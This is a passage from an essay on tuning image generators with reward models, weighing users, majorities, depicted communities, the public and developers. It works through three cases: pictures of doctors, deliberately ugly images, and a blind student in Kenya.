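One of the podcast's hosts suggested that original art might satisfy values people already hold without realising it. A generator could then be both original and fully aligned. Helliwell answered that a system would have no access to values that people are not yet aware of. That seems right for a reward model, which learns from choices people have made.

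Still, most pictures that nobody likes today will never be admired, as with those the Salon rejected, so a developer who ignored current taste would mainly produce bad pictures. Helliwell also accepts that users may want a generator to match their taste, and that ethics limits what AI should do for art. In one of her examples, an AI inspired by restaurants where people eat in the dark permanently damages people's sight to give them a new experience. Her argument is a good reason to let users turn the tuning down or ask for strange results, but a much weaker reason to make strange results the default.

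### "A doctor", with nothing else specified

Suppose annotators compare pictures that differ only in the doctor's gender and choose the man 55% of the time. Under the tuning formula used for the country road, with β at 0.1 and an original generator that drew men and women equally often, 88% of the doctors would be men. No annotator chose that proportion, since they each saw only two pictures at a time and nobody asked them what mix of doctors they would like to see in a thousand.

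So even a firm believer in majority rule has no reason to accept this default. The user hasn't expressed a wish either. Doctors from groups that the generator seldom draws have an interest in appearing, and the public has an interest in not learning from pictures that only certain people become doctors. A skilled judge in Hume's sense could say which doctor is better drawn, but that skill doesn't help decide which people should appear. Helliwell's case for departing from current taste doesn't help much, since the issue is mainly ethical.

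These claimants agree that the score shouldn't decide, but they may disagree about which mix of groups the pictures should show. One person might want the proportions in the actual medical workforce, which differ by country. Another might want every group to appear equally often. Workforce statistics can't settle whether pictures should match the workforce. Of Coyne's models, extension and authority remain. The developer could choose a mix and publish it, or ask a representative panel and agree to follow its decision. The panel has the better claim because the choice mostly affects people outside the company.

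Scores fitted to one person raise a harder conflict, between that person's preferences and the public's interest. If Ana has usually chosen pictures of men, a generator that uses a score fitted to her choices would draw male doctors when she doesn't specify a gender. That hardly matters for a picture she keeps to herself, but the public has a much stronger interest if she is illustrating a careers brochure. The generator can't distinguish these uses unless she states her purpose.

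### A picture that is ugly on purpose

The easiest case is a user who explicitly asks for an ugly picture, such as a blurred, gloomy street in clashing colours for an anti-war poster. The user has a strong claim to be served, and the majority still gets attractive pictures by default for other prompts. Guo and colleagues point to Dada, an art movement that used deliberate ugliness to confront the absurdity and horror of the First World War.

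Hume's view also supports the request. He thought that the rules of art only generalise from what has pleased people, and wrote that if supposed faults "are found to please, they cannot be faults". Bourdieu's working-class viewer might approve of the poster because its ugliness serves a purpose, and his educated viewer might approve of it because of its form. Helliwell would welcome the departure from ordinary taste. For training, annotators should report whether the street looks blurred and gloomy, and leave their own taste out.

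The developer is the only party likely to object, if it doesn't want ugly pictures associated with its name. Owning the model may entitle it to refuse the request. Ownership doesn't justify drawing a clean, sunny street instead and presenting it as what the user asked for, because a user who gets a refusal at least knows to try another generator.

The agreement ends when an ugly image insults people. If the user asks for an ugly caricature of an ethnic group, the people depicted have a strong objection, and so do many of the people who will see it. The user still has just as strong a claim to choose a blurry image, but that claim doesn't extend to insulting a group.

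### A disabled student

The prompt "a blind student in a classroom in Kenya" involves nearly all the claimants. The user wants a usable picture. Most users may prefer a touching or glossy version. The organisation that represents blind learners has its own priorities, such as correctly placed hands. Viewers may form their idea of blind education from the result, and the developer wants to avoid complaints.

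Most of them can agree about the braille machine. Whether it could work is a question of fact, and people who use braille machines are the best source of evidence. They are also Hume's qualified judges here, since they have the practice to notice a small error and can show it to others. A majority preference for a sleeker machine should not count against their judgment.

How independent or cheerful the student should look is not a fact of the same kind. The Community Scorer researchers say they follow Coyne's authority model here by relying on a single community lead. This seems to conflict with Coyne's view that a lone annotator has no authority and that a pool should be random or representative. But Coyne also lists consent and democratic representation among possible sources of authority. A lead with a real mandate is more like an elected delegate than a lone juror. The mandate would be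 stronger if members could replace the lead. It would bind a generator's developer only if the developer had agreed to follow the ratings.

The community's wishes conflict with the public's interest in accurate pictures. If many schools have broken equipment, pictures that always show blind students thriving could give donors a false impression. This is close to the polished reality that Guo and colleagues fear, except that the people depicted would have requested it. A reasonable compromise is to follow the community's preferences when the prompt leaves the scene open, and the user's when the prompt asks for an underfunded school. The braille machine should be correct in both cases, unless the user asks for a broken one.

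### Different claimants for different features

In all three cases, the claimants conflict less when each decides only some features of the picture. Coyne similarly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and training each with the model that suits it.

| Feature | Who should decide | What annotators should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the prompt specifies | The user, within limits that protect others | Evidence that the picture matches |
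| Extra fingers, wrong shadows, unusable equipment | Nobody's taste, unless the user asks for the fault | Evidence from people who can spot it |
| How a group appears, if left open | The group | Authority, with a mandate from its members |
| Who appears across many pictures, if left open | The wider public | Authority, through a representative panel |
| Light, colour and mood, if left open | The user's known taste, then the majority or an openly opinionated developer | Evidence about taste, or extension of the developer's |

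The public can also help set the limits in the first row. For offensiveness, Coyne would use evidence of community standards.

This division is harder to carry out than it looks in the table, because features affect one another. Softer light can make a blind student look dignified or pitiful. The community leads couldn't reliably separate representation from picture quality, and the audit of stereotypes found that raising a general score could change who appeared in the picture. Even if the reward models were separate, each would therefore still influence the features assigned to the others.

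Somebody must also decide how much each reward counts, and that decision can determine which claimant's preferences prevail. Suppose picture A gets 0.9 for beauty and 0.2 for how well it represents blind students, while B gets 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, B wins 1.3 to 1.1. If beauty counts double, A wins 2.0 to 1.9.

A minimum would protect the students better. If every picture had to score at least 0.5 for representation, picture A would fail however beautiful it was, and beauty could decide among the pictures that passed. A minimum suits claims about dignity or working equipment, because extra beauty doesn't make up for getting either wrong. But someone still has to choose the minimum. Coyne leaves the weighing of conflicting values unresolved and suggests asking again whether extension, evidence or authority should settle it. In practice the developer answers that question first,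 because the organisation for blind learners can set the minimum only with the developer's permission.
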